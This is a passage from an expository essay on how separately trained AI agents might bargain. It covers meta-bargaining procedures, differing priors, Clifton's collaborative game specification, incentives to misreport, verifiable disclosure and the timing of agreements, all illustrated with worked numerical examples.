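In some problems, the choice of bargaining solution makes no difference. Stastny and colleagues call a game symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the two players could get, they could also get those payoffs swapped. In such games, any rule that treats the players impartially can recommend the same thing, such as a fair coin toss between the two players' favourite outcomes.

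Even in lopsided games, the rules can exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two equilibria, one worth 15 to the first player and 10 to the second, and another worth 1 and 11. The latter is efficient, since the second player prefers it, but no impartial rule would choose it. But when several efficient outcomes can each be justified by a reasonable principle, AI systems whose developers trained them separately on different principles can fail to cooperate even though each is trying to be fair.

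### Bargaining over the solution itself

If the agents disagree about the solution, perhaps they can bargain over that too, which economists call meta-bargaining. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits the game theorist Eric van Damme with the first model of it.

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed the following procedure:

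1. Each party names a bargaining solution.
2. They apply both solutions to the problem, and each party demands what its own solution gives it.
3. They remove every outcome in which either party gets more than it has just demanded.
4. They apply the same two solutions to the smaller problem that remains, and repeat.

In the example, A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 71.4 units, while B names Nash and demands 40. They remove every outcome that gives A more than 71.4. (B couldn't use more than 40 anyway.)

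A's ideal payoff is now 71.4 instead of 100, and B's is still 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the 100 units in proportion to those ideals, so A's new demand is 100 × 71.4 / (71.4 + 40), or 64.1. The Nash solution still gives B 40. In the next round, A's ideal is 64.1 and its demand falls to 61.6. The demand keeps falling towards 60, so the agents end up with B's preferred division of 60/40.

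B's demand never changes because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The 60/40 division remains available after each round, so the Nash solution still selects it. A's demand falls because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on A's ideal payoff, which each round lowers.

A therefore gains nothing from naming Kalai–Smorodinsky when B names the Nash solution. If both named Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would agree on 71.4/28.6 at once. But B could then raise its share from 28.6 to 40 by switching to the Nash solution, so both naming Kalai–Smorodinsky is not a Nash equilibrium.

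The main theorem of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* generalises this. Suppose the parties can name any solution that is Pareto-efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. (Risk sensitivity means, roughly, that a party does not lose when the other becomes more risk-averse.) Then the Nash solution is the only one that both parties can name in equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Naming another solution can also be an equilibrium in particular problems, such as symmetric ones, where all these solutions pick the same outcome.

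The same work shows why some such procedure would be useful. For any problem, the outcomes that the permitted solutions select form a connected set, with no gaps. Nash gives A 60 units and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it 71.4, so for any number in between, some permitted solution gives A exactly that amount. An agent that wants 65 or 68 units can therefore find a principled rule to back its demand.

Van Damme's result has two limitations that later work tried to remove. One is that the procedure can waste resources. If A names Nash and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands of 60 and 28.6 become upper limits after the first round, and the remaining 11.4 units go unused. In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the procedure is not always Pareto-efficient and presents a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

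The other limitation is that parties can name only certain solutions. A party committed to the egalitarian solution can't take part, because that solution isn't scale invariant. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, describes a different game that also supports the Nash solution but lets any number of parties name any bargaining solution.

### Other procedures support other solutions

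Sensible procedures do not all lead to the Nash solution, so the agents lack one strong reason to start there. In 1988 the economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, rather than the Nash solution, is the only one that is always an equilibrium. Chun's version is not always efficient either. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs some of its defects and still favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure in another way, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game.

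Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, reaches another result with a step-by-step procedure that averages the two sides' proposals. This procedure rewards extreme positions because each party does best, whatever the other does, by proposing its own dictatorial solution, the rule that gives it as much as possible. When both do so, the result is the discrete Raiffa solution.

To find the discrete Raiffa solution, we give each party half of the most it could gain, treat the result as the new disagreement point, and repeat:

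- A could gain 100 units and B could gain 40, so they start with 50 and 20.
- With B sure of 20, A could rise to 80. With A sure of 50, B could rise to 40. Half of each gain takes them to 65 and 30.
- A could now rise to 70 and B to 35, and half of each gain takes them to 67.5 and 32.5, which uses up all 100 units.

Both agents have named the most selfish rule they could and still reach an efficient and fairly moderate agreement. This is encouraging for agents that can't trust each other to name a fair rule. The agreement also gives A 7.5 units more than van Damme's procedure would.

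*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) presents the Minimal Agreement Procedure for parties that propose different solutions. It improves the disagreement point at each stage, whereas van Damme's procedure removes each party's best outcomes, and it ends at a Pareto-efficient outcome. For illustration, suppose the new disagreement point gives each party the smaller of the two amounts the proposed solutions award it. In the example, A is then sure of 60 units and B of 28.6. Only 11.4 units remain, and either agent could use all of them, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both split them evenly. A finishes with 65.7 and B with 34.3.

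This looks like a reasonable compromise, but B would rather use van Damme's procedure and get 40, and A would rather use Chun's and get 71.4. The table below shows the outcome of each procedure in the example. In the Anbarci and Yi row, A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and B names Nash. In the other rows, both parties name the rule that the procedure favours.

| Procedure | Rule it favours | A's units | B's units |
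|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme | Nash | 60 | 40 |
| Chun | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Naeve-Steinweg (averaging) | Each party's own dictatorial solution | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Anbarci and Yi (as illustrated) | – | 65.7 | 34.3 |

### Does the problem just move up another level?

One objection is that choosing a procedure is another selection problem. If A insists on Chun's procedure and B insists on van Damme's, A expects 71.4 units and B expects 40. Their expectations add up to 111.4, the same total as when they disagreed about the solution. Bargaining over the procedure would require yet another procedure.

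Stastny and colleagues' definition of norms for AI agents has the same structure. Agents that follow different norms might use a higher-order norm to choose between those norms, but the framework also allows their higher-order norms to differ.

The same variety appears outside meta-bargaining. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the research agenda Nash began, which connects cooperative solutions with games that the parties could actually play. Different procedures lead to different solutions there too, so the fact that some procedure supports a solution is fairly weak evidence in its favour.

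The objection need not be fatal, because people often coordinate without first justifying a rule. A focal point is an option that stands out, so that each party expects the other to choose it and has reason to choose it too. Rasmusen notes that a 50–50 split is focal when people divide a sum of money, even though the game has infinitely many equilibria. People can settle on an even split without proving that it is correct. The regress can therefore stop at any level where the parties' expectations match, which might happen with a simple or well-known procedure.

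The Nash solution is probably the best candidate for a focal point because it is the oldest of the four and many different arguments lead to it. Besides the results of van Damme, Trockel and Mariotti, Vartiainen (2007) cites work by Border and Segal, who asked what preferences an arbitrator should have over bargaining solutions and found support for Nash. Marco-Gil and colleagues show that their own procedure can produce the Nash solution even when neither party proposes it. An agent that expects its counterpart to know this literature might reasonably guess that the counterpart will think of Nash first.

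This is a plausible guess, but these theorems can't establish it. They show what follows from certain axioms or is stable under certain rules, while whether an option is focal depends on what the other party will expect. There is also some evidence against it. Clifton named both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as examples that agents might use, and Kokotajlo named the same two as examples that might lead agents into war.

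Relying on focal points also makes the procedures less important. If two agents can coordinate on van Damme's procedure because it stands out, they could perhaps have coordinated directly on the Nash solution, which is better known and gives the same result. A procedure helps only if it is easier to agree on than a solution. It might be, since a party that would never accept the other's solution outright may accept a process that lets it propose its own.

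However, A can do the arithmetic above before agreeing. If it knows that van Damme's procedure will give it 60 units instead of 71.4, it has as much reason to resist the procedure as to resist the Nash solution. That reason is much weaker if A has to choose before it knows which bargaining problems it will face, because it can't yet tell which procedure will favour it.

Timing also matters because an agent may have already committed to demand whatever the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it in the original problem. That agent can't follow van Damme's procedure, since it would have to accept less after the first round. It would have needed a looser commitment from the start, such as to name the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in whatever procedure the two agents adopt.

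## Can the two agents agree on a model of the facts?

In the example of the 100 units, A and B both knew that B could use at most 40. Suppose now that neither is sure, because the cap depends on how much work B's owner will have next month. Both agents have committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but A estimates the cap at 40 and B estimates it at 60. A therefore demands 71.4 units and B demands 37.5. The demands total 108.9 units, so bargaining fails and both get nothing, even though both agents are honest and apply the same rule. If they had both committed to the Nash solution, A would have demanded 60 units and B 50, so bargaining would still have failed.

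Under Clifton's proposal, the agents would agree on a world-model before dividing anything. That is difficult, partly because they can draw different conclusions from the same evidence and partly because each can gain by lying.

### The prior selection problem

An agent's prior is the probabilities it assigns before it looks at the evidence. Game theorists usually assume that players who are unsure about each other have a common prior, but AI agents from different developers may well not have one.

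Agents with different models of their situation can fail to reach a bargain that would have suited both. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents that disagree about whether a threat is credible.

Suppose a target loses 20 if it gives in to a threat and 100 if the threatener carries it out, which would also hurt the threatener. Some threateners have committed to carrying out the threat and others are bluffing, and the target can't tell which kind it faces. Giving in is better for the target if there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener is committed.

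The target puts that chance at 10%, but the threatener assumes that the target puts it at 50%, as the threatener would in its place. The threatener therefore expects the target to give in, binds itself and makes the threat. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both.

If both agents had shared a prior of 10%, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to bind itself. If they had shared a prior of 50%, the target would have given in, and the threatener would have extorted it without having to carry out the threat.

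### When the data fit several models

More evidence may not bring the two agents' probabilities together, because evidence about other agents is often ambiguous, and sometimes no amount of it is enough. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable if other models predict exactly the same observations. Weak identifiability is the more general problem that the available data aren't enough to tell the models apart reliably.

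Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $100. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything.

Suppose a proposer has watched a responder play many times, and the responder always turns down offers below $20. One explanation is that the responder hates unfair treatment. Another is that it wants a reputation for refusing bad offers, so that it gets better ones later. In Clifton's model, the responder regards anything below $40 as unfair and accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds the sum of two amounts:

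| | Cost of being treated unfairly | Value of a tough reputation | Lowest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fairness | $15 | $5 | Just over $20 |
| Mostly reputation | $5 | $15 | Just over $20 |

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every game the proposer has seen, so the proposer will give each explanation the same probability as it did at the start, however many games it watches.

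The proposer must now make the responder an offer in a game both know is a one-off. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder will accept anything above $15 if the fairness explanation is right and anything above $5 if the reputation explanation is right. A proposer that is 90% confident in the reputation explanation can offer $16 and keep $84 for certain, or offer $6 for a 90% chance of keeping $94, an average of $84.60, so it offers $6. If the responder really cares about fairness, it refuses, and both get nothing.

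Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that would produce a bad outcome. In this version, the lower offer looks better by only 60 cents, and at 50% confidence the proposer would have offered $16 and made a deal. But the example shows that a proposer can't count on experience to correct a bad prior.

The right experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers who study the ultimatum game keep it anonymous so that players have no reputation to protect. An AI agent observing others in the real world has less control over the conditions, and Clifton gives two reasons to expect strategic behaviour to be especially hard to model. There are more models to consider, since A's model of B may have to include B's model of A, and so on. Agents also have reasons to hide what they are like, as when a responder that cares only about its reputation wants to look like one that would refuse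 on principle.

Clifton suggests choosing agents' priors carefully and making sure that agents consider every model that fits the data. Both should help an agent avoid serious mistakes. Neither ensures that two agents have the same prior, because more than one prior may be a careful choice.

### Collaborative game specification

If agents won't arrive at the same model on their own, they can construct one together through Clifton's collaborative game specification, which works as follows:

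1. Each agent starts with a private model of the situation. If the model is only implicit in a neural network, its developers use transparency tools to extract it.
2. Each agent reports a model to the other, which may differ from the one it believes.
3. Each agent compares the other's report with its own model and decides whether to accept it.
4. If both accept, they combine the reports by a method that both allow, such as taking the average.
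5. They apply a bargaining solution that both allow to the combined model, and act on the result.

If either agent rejects the other's report, both fall back on their default strategies, which are whatever they would have done without the procedure.

In the example of the 100 units, A reports a cap of 40 and B reports 60, so they use the average, 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. Each gets a little less than it would have demanded, but the demands are now compatible. Real agents would have to combine far more than one number, since a full model describes how part of the world would develop under each plan they might agree on.

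Developers could train agents to use the procedure by demonstrating it or by trying out different reporting strategies in a simulator. Clifton sees writing down such complicated models as a major practical challenge.

### The incentive to lie

So far, both agents have reported what they believe. Suppose instead that B knows its cap is 40 and A has to rely on B's report. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B gets 28.6 units if it reports honestly. If it reports a cap of 60, its apparent ideal payoff rises and it gets 37.5 units, all of which it can use.

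B's best lie is to report a cap of 66.7, which gets it exactly the 40 units it can use. Averaging the two agents' reports doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If A reports 40, B can report 93.3 to bring the average up to 66.7. A might respond by understating the cap, and the two lies could cancel out, but only if each agent correctly guesses how much the other will lie.

This lie is useless under the Nash solution, which already gives B its full 40 units. If B reported 60, it would get 50 and have no use for the last 10. But other lies could help B under the Nash solution, such as exaggerating what it would get if talks failed, as the agent with a fallback on another cluster could have done, or misstating its attitude to risk.

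As an example of the second lie, suppose that both agents can use all 100 units. A's payoff is the number of units it gets, and B's payoff is the square root of the number it gets. B is therefore risk-averse and prefers a certain 50 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The Nash solution then gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. If B claims to be indifferent to risk, like A, the problem looks symmetric and B gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same lie raises B's share from 38.2 to 50.

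Economists were studying lies of this kind by the late 1970s. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) contains the main early result for the Nash solution. Two parties divide a single good, and each may claim any degree of risk aversion. Each does best to claim as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the other claims. When both do so, they split the good equally.

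Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) extended the analysis to several goods and to a class of solutions that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In Sobel's game, the parties choose which payoff functions to report, and the bargaining solution then divides the goods. One kind of division is always an equilibrium outcome, and it is roughly what the parties would get if each had the same budget and bought what it really wanted at prices that matched supply to demand.

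So lying need not lead to disaster, and the outcome can even be fairly attractive. But a bargaining solution that responds to risk aversion has little point if everyone claims not to be risk-averse. Sobel's result also suggests that the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions could matter less than it seems, since both can produce the same divisions when both parties lie. However, these results are about equilibria, so they offer no assurance to two agents that wrongly predict each other's lies.

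### Why honesty requires refusals

If the agents can only talk, A can discourage lies by sometimes refusing to deal. In Clifton's procedure, an agent rejects reports that are too far from its own model, because a large gap is evidence of lying. But an honest report can also be far from the agent's model if that model is wrong.

Suppose B's cap is either 40 or 60. B knows which. A has an estimate that is right 80% of the time, but B doesn't know what that estimate is. A accepts any report of 40, but if B reports 60 when A's estimate is 40, A refuses to deal and both get nothing.

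If the cap is really 40, B averages 28.6 units by telling the truth and 7.5 by falsely reporting 60, because the false report succeeds only 20% of the time. If the cap is really 60, B gets 37.5 units 80% of the time by telling the truth, an average of 30, compared with 28.6 for reporting 40. B is therefore honest in both cases, but when the cap is 60, one deal in five fails even though nobody has lied.

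A can reduce this waste by refusing only three in ten suspicious reports, which is just enough to make lying unprofitable. Only 6% of honest reports of 60 then lead to a refusal. A can't reduce this rate to zero, because if it never refused, B would always report 60. Clifton notes that agents using this simple version of the procedure must sometimes fail to agree on a model, even in equilibrium.

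A also has to commit to its refusals in advance. Once B has reported 60, A would get 62.5 units by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it will be tempted to accept regardless of what it suspects.

### The noisy Chicken simulation

Clifton tested the procedure in a simulation of Chicken in which each agent observes the same true payoff table with different random errors, whose size is set by a parameter σ = 0.5. By default, each agent works out which equilibrium has the higher total payoff in its own version of the table and plays its part in that equilibrium. Because of the errors, the agents sometimes choose different equilibria, and they crash a quarter of the time.

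With collaborative game specification, the agents first exchange tables. Each can distort one number in its own favour, the first agent's payoff for going straight while the other swerves. Clifton allowed distortions of 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 and σ. If the agents' reports differ by 8σ or more, they reject the procedure and play their defaults. Otherwise they average the two tables and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the averaged table. Since they then use the same table, they can crash only if they reject the procedure.

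Clifton ran 1,000 replicates and treated the choice of distortion as a game between the two developers, each of whom wants its own agent to do well. The game had one Nash equilibrium.

The simulation illustrates how the procedure works but is a weak test of whether refusals keep agents honest. Clifton chose the cutoff of 8σ by trial and error, and it is very lenient. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, even two agents that exaggerate as much as they can will give reports that far apart only about once in 90,000 encounters. Each developer would then have little reason to avoid the largest distortion, and the two distortions would cancel out in the average. The limit on the size of the lies would constrain the agents more than the risk of refusal would. Clifton says that in practice, training would determine the cutoff as well.

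The setting is also very idealised, as Clifton stresses. Real developers will not get together and choose agents whose strategies are in equilibrium.

Even if two agents agree on a model, it may be wrong. For example, Clifton imagines agents that underestimate how often a warning system falsely reports a nuclear launch. They might put their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing that nobody would ever fire them. The agents could also agree on an accurate model in which conflict is an equilibrium. Training agents to write down goals and maximise them in negotiations might also encourage them to do so elsewhere, where it could be dangerous.

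### What verification changes

Refusals are necessary because A can't check what B says. Suppose B can prove its cap, perhaps by letting A inspect its queue of jobs. If the cap is 60, B will want to show this, since it gets more that way. A can then infer that if B stays silent, its cap is lower. That gives B a reason to show a cap of 50 too, and so on down, until silence implies the lowest possible cap. Economists call this full unravelling. When it occurs, the option to prove the facts is enough to reveal them.

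Unravelling can fail if providing proof uses up resources, if A is unsure whether B can prove anything, or if the proof reveals something else that B needs to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of the last problem in which two countries dispute territory. The first makes an offer, and if the second rejects it, they fight. The first country doesn't know whether the second is strong or weak. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack there would benefit the first country, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack on a guess.

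Suppose a strong second country would win a war 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and that fighting would cause each side losses worth a tenth of the territory. A strong country will reject any offer below 70% of the territory, while a weak one will accept 10%. If the first country thinks there is only a 10% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer 10%, which leads to war if the second country is strong.

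Both countries would prefer a settlement that gave the strong country, say, 80%. The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. The first country could then offer only 70% and launch its sneak attack. That would leave the strong country worse off than if it had fought, so it keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before it reveals anything. If all the devices are committed to the same plan, including disclosure, each reveals its owner's private information and carries out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the other players' devices reveal nothing to that player and punish it. In the example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had already bound itself to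 offer 80% and not to attack.

The paper proves a folk theorem for such devices. An outcome can be an equilibrium if the players could bring it about together and each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects to get at least as much from it as it would while the others punished it. The punishers may have to keep their own information secret for the punishment to work, so unconditional disclosure isn't enough.

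The economist Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who cannot disclose anything. Her theorem applies only to outcomes in which nobody could gain by lying about their private information. In some well-known bargaining problems, that requirement rules out every efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because a player in their model can withhold information but can't disclose anything false.

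The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove their private information, and to make both their actions and their disclosures depend on other players' devices. They also need a trustworthy shared source of random numbers and a common prior. Like Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem, the theorem doesn't determine which of the many efficient outcomes the players will reach.

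Devices that recognise only exact copies of themselves are fragile, as McAfee's program is. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the other players' programs, building on Oesterheld's. With a small probability ε it discloses or cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever but leaves it slightly exploitable. If u is the highest payoff available to any player, nobody can gain more than u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by using a different program. When u is 100, that limit is about 2 for an ε of 1% and 23.5 for an ε of 10%.

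An agent that publishes its source code may reveal its private information along with its strategy. To avoid this, it could keep the two in separate modules and publish only the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each agent's device would do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. Developers might still need to coordinate, because agents trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

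### When the agents disagree about priors

Proof can reveal a hidden fact, but agents that have seen all the same facts can still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest, rational agents with a common prior must have the same opinion on a question if their opinions on it are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that such agents can reach approximate agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, and that the computations this requires are feasible.

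Honest agents with a common prior could therefore settle many factual disagreements by talking, but without a common prior they may never settle them. In the ultimatum game, one observer might begin 90% confident in the reputation explanation and another only 50%. Sharing records of every game either has seen won't change their confidence, because both explanations fit the records equally well.

An agent's prior is a fact about the agent, so better transparency could stop B from lying about it. But learning that B's prior really is 50% doesn't by itself give A a reason to adopt it.

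The agents can keep different beliefs, however, as long as they agree on a probability to use in the bargain. They could average their priors, provided they can verify each other's priors or deter lies about them. They could also agree on a way to score probabilities against data both have seen, and use whichever probability scores best. This scoring would resolve many disagreements, but not the one about the ultimatum game, where the scores are tied.

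When the evidence fits more than one model, the agents will often prefer different ones. Suppose A and B have shared everything they know, and the data fit a cap of 40 and a cap of 60 equally well. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, using 40 instead of 60 gives A 8.9 units more and B 8.9 units less. Choosing a model is then another bargaining problem, with nearly as much at stake as the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which made a difference of 11.4 units.

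This weakens Clifton's original suggestion that equilibrium selection can be partly separated from thinking more. The separation works well for facts that the agents can discover or prove, but less well for priors, because an agent that has finished thinking may still need its counterpart to accept a prior that the evidence doesn't favour.

Before their agents meet, developers could reduce the problem by coordinating on priors or on how the agents form them. In the formal version of collaborative game specification, the common prior comes from the environments in which developers train their agents. Clifton assumes that both developers train on the same range of environments and that the agents later face that range, but accepts that neither assumption will hold in reality. The developers also face their own equilibrium and prior selection problems when they decide how to train their agents.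 Clifton leaves open how much the procedure would help if the developers do not coordinate.

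## Is it better to fix the rule now and divide later?

Clifton's proposal fixes the rule early and leaves the division until the agents meet and know more. Agents that already know each other could instead agree now on a plan for every case they can foresee. Economists call such a plan *ex ante*, because the parties agree to it before they learn the facts, and a division made afterwards *ex post*. A plan lets the parties trade a larger share in one case for a smaller share in another. They lose that opportunity if they wait, but a plan has to rest on today's forecasts.

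### What waiting costs

Suppose A and B will have 100 units of computing power to divide. Either of them can use all 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A unit is always worth 1 to B, but its value to A depends on which of two equally likely cases occurs. It is worth 1 to A in the first case and 3 in the second, when A has more urgent work.

If the agents wait until they know which case has arisen, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 units in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the scale of A's payoffs. A gets a payoff of 50 in the first case and 150 in the second, for an average of 100, while B averages 50.

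If they apply the Nash solution now, they choose the plan that maximises the product of their expected payoffs. That plan gives B everything in the first case and A everything in the second.

| | Units in the first case (A/B) | Units in the second case (A/B) | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution afterwards | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100 | 50 |
| Nash solution beforehand | 0/100 | 100/0 | 150 | 50 |

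Waiting therefore leaves A worse off by 50 and B no better off. Under the plan, A gives up 50 units when they are worth 1 each to it and receives 50 when they are worth 3 each. The agents can't make that trade once they know the case, because one of them would give up units for nothing. The plan has to be binding for the same reason. If the first case arises, A gets nothing and would much rather apply the Nash solution afresh and take half.

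This kind of waste is very common. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) shows that a contract applying the Nash solution separately in each case is almost always inefficient when judged before the case is known, at least when the range of possible payoffs has a smooth boundary. In the paper's example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier will share a profit of $9 million, $12 million or $15 million, depending on whether each has old or new technology ready in time. The supplier is risk-averse and the laptop maker is not. If they apply the Nash solution once the profit is known, the supplier gets a third, so a supplier that knows it will have only the old chip faces an even chance of $3 million or $4 million. It would prefer a certain $3.5 million, which would cost the laptop maker the same on average.

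The waste can be small, though. With the payoffs in this example, the gamble is worth about $3.48 million to the supplier, so waiting costs it only about half a percent. The cost was much larger in the two-case example because A's need for the units changed so much while B's stayed the same.

Agents that plan this way must also choose how to extend the Nash solution to their plans. De Clippel and colleagues describe two versions. One, due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, pays the supplier $4 million whether the chip is old or new. The other, due to Roger Myerson, pays $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one, so a supplier with a new chip prefers Myerson's version and one with an old chip prefers Harsanyi and Selten's. De Clippel and colleagues give an argument for Myerson's version that uses a bargaining game in which the risk of breakdown becomes very small. But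 two agents that had agreed only to "use the Nash solution" could still disagree about which version to use.

### When timing doesn't matter

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a linear rule for collective choice that always picks an efficient outcome must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. A linear rule gives the same expected payoffs whether the parties apply it before or after they learn the facts, as Prettenthaler (2008) explains in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*.

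In the two-case example, maximising the simple total gives A everything in the second case. Both agents value units equally in the first case, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. If ties go to B, the expected payoffs are 150 for A and 50 for B, no matter when the agents apply the rule.

Myerson's second theorem relaxes linearity to concavity, which requires only that nobody does worse by choosing early. If the rule must also be efficient and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, it has to be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The egalitarian solution gives each agent an expected payoff of 62.5 if they wait and 75 if they choose early. Myerson, quoted by Prettenthaler, says the timing "would never be a cause for dispute" because everyone prefers to choose early.

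The parties may no longer prefer the plan later. In Prettenthaler's example, a society of two people faces a 5% chance of disaster. It chooses the plan that gives the worse-off person the highest expected payoff, and the two people's expected payoffs are 525 and 970. If the disaster happens, that plan leaves them with 1,000 and 400. By the same egalitarian standard, the society would then prefer to redistribute so that each person gets 500.

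The Nash solution violates concavity, so the agents can disagree about when to bargain. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, each worth 1 to either agent, and there is an even chance that B can use only 40 of them rather than all 100. If they wait to find out, the Nash solution gives A 60 units in the first case and 50 in the second, so A averages 55 and B averages 45. If they agree in advance on a division for each case, B can take 40 units in the first and 60 in the second, so the Nash solution gives each of them an average of 50. A therefore prefers to wait and B prefers to plan, even though no units are wasted either way.

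*The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (Perles and Maschler, 1981) presents a solution for two parties that avoids such disputes. Parties who follow it always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting. According to *The Maschler-Perles solution* (Rosenmüller, 2011), it is the only solution with this property that also satisfies the usual invariance conditions, including scale invariance. It therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between the parties' payoffs, unlike Myerson's utilitarian and egalitarian rules. However, it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

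When B can use only 40 units, the super-additive solution gives A the 60 units that B can't use and divides the other 40 evenly, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. When B has no cap, each gets 50. A therefore averages 65 if the agents wait, and it also gets 65 if they apply the solution beforehand. In the two-case example, planning raises both agents' expected payoffs, from 100 and 50 to about 118 and 61.

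This property is attractive, but B is unlikely to accept 20 units for it when the Nash solution would give B 40 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 28.6. The solution also doesn't extend to larger groups, since Perles proved in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) that no solution satisfies the same axioms with three players.

### Uncertain disagreement points

The parties may know what they can agree on but not what will happen if they fail to agree. Thomson and Chun (1990) studied this problem in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. One condition in this literature is disagreement point concavity. Bossert and Peters (1999) explain in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* that under this condition, the parties should never prefer waiting to learn the disagreement point over settling now on the basis of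 expected payoffs.

Suppose B can use at most 40 units, and there is an even chance that A could get 60 units elsewhere if talks failed. The Nash solution gives A 60 units if it has no fallback and 80 if it does, so A averages 70 by waiting. If the agents settle now and count A's fallback as 30, its average, A gets only 65. A therefore prefers to wait, so the Nash solution violates the condition.

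Under the version of the egalitarian solution that can leave units unused, A averages 60 and B averages 30 if they wait. If they settle now, A gets 65 and B gets 35. Both gain, partly because they avoid the case in which 20 units are wasted.

Egalitarian solutions do well on this test, but other reasonable conditions do not rule out the Nash solution. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) derives a family of solutions that includes both and needs further axioms to choose between them.

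### The case for waiting

All these calculations assume that the agents know the possible cases, how likely each one is and what each outcome would be worth. An agent that plans early may be wrong about any of these, and a plan can be very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a unit will be worth 1.01 to A in the second case instead of 3. The Nash solution applied beforehand still gives A everything in that case and nothing in the first. If the value is 0.99, the plan reverses, and A gets everything in the first case and nothing in the second. The expected payoffs hardly change, but each agent's share in each case changes completely. Nakamura (2023), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality*, points out that in practice we can only approximate which agreements are feasible and what they are worth, so a solution's outcome should not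 change much when the problem differs slightly from the forecast.

The more serious difficulty arises when the agents have different beliefs. Suppose a unit is worth 1 to both agents in both cases, so they have no reason to trade across cases. But A is 90% sure that the second case will arise, and B is 90% sure of the first. The Nash solution applied to their expected payoffs again gives B everything in the first case and A everything in the second. This plan is a bet in which each agent expects to get 90 units instead of 50, although there are only 100 to divide and one of them will get nothing.

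If A's estimate is correct, A will average 90 units and B will average 10, although B could have had 50 by waiting. The bet transfers units from the agent with the worse model to the agent with the better one. An agent that knows it has the better model therefore has a reason to push for an early plan, and the other agent would be wise to refuse.

Differing beliefs don't necessarily stop agents from agreeing early, and some work by the economist Muhamet Yıldız suggests they can encourage it. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* studies parties that are too optimistic about their chances to make future offers. Such optimism can delay agreement, but if it is strong enough and will last long enough, they agree at once. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, two agents with different beliefs about the future negotiate how to share the risk in their assets. As they learn more, some contracts become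 unacceptable to one of them, and by the payment date no trade is possible. Immediate agreement is always an equilibrium outcome in that model, and the result is efficient by the agents' own beliefs. Whether it is good for them depends on whether they are sharing a risk or betting against each other.

A plan also gives agents new reasons to lie. In the original two-case example, suppose only A can tell which case has arisen. Under the plan, A would announce the second case every time and take all 100 units. If the agents had waited and used the Nash solution, A would have gotten 50 units whatever it announced. De Clippel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that private information becomes public or verifiable before the parties carry out the contract.

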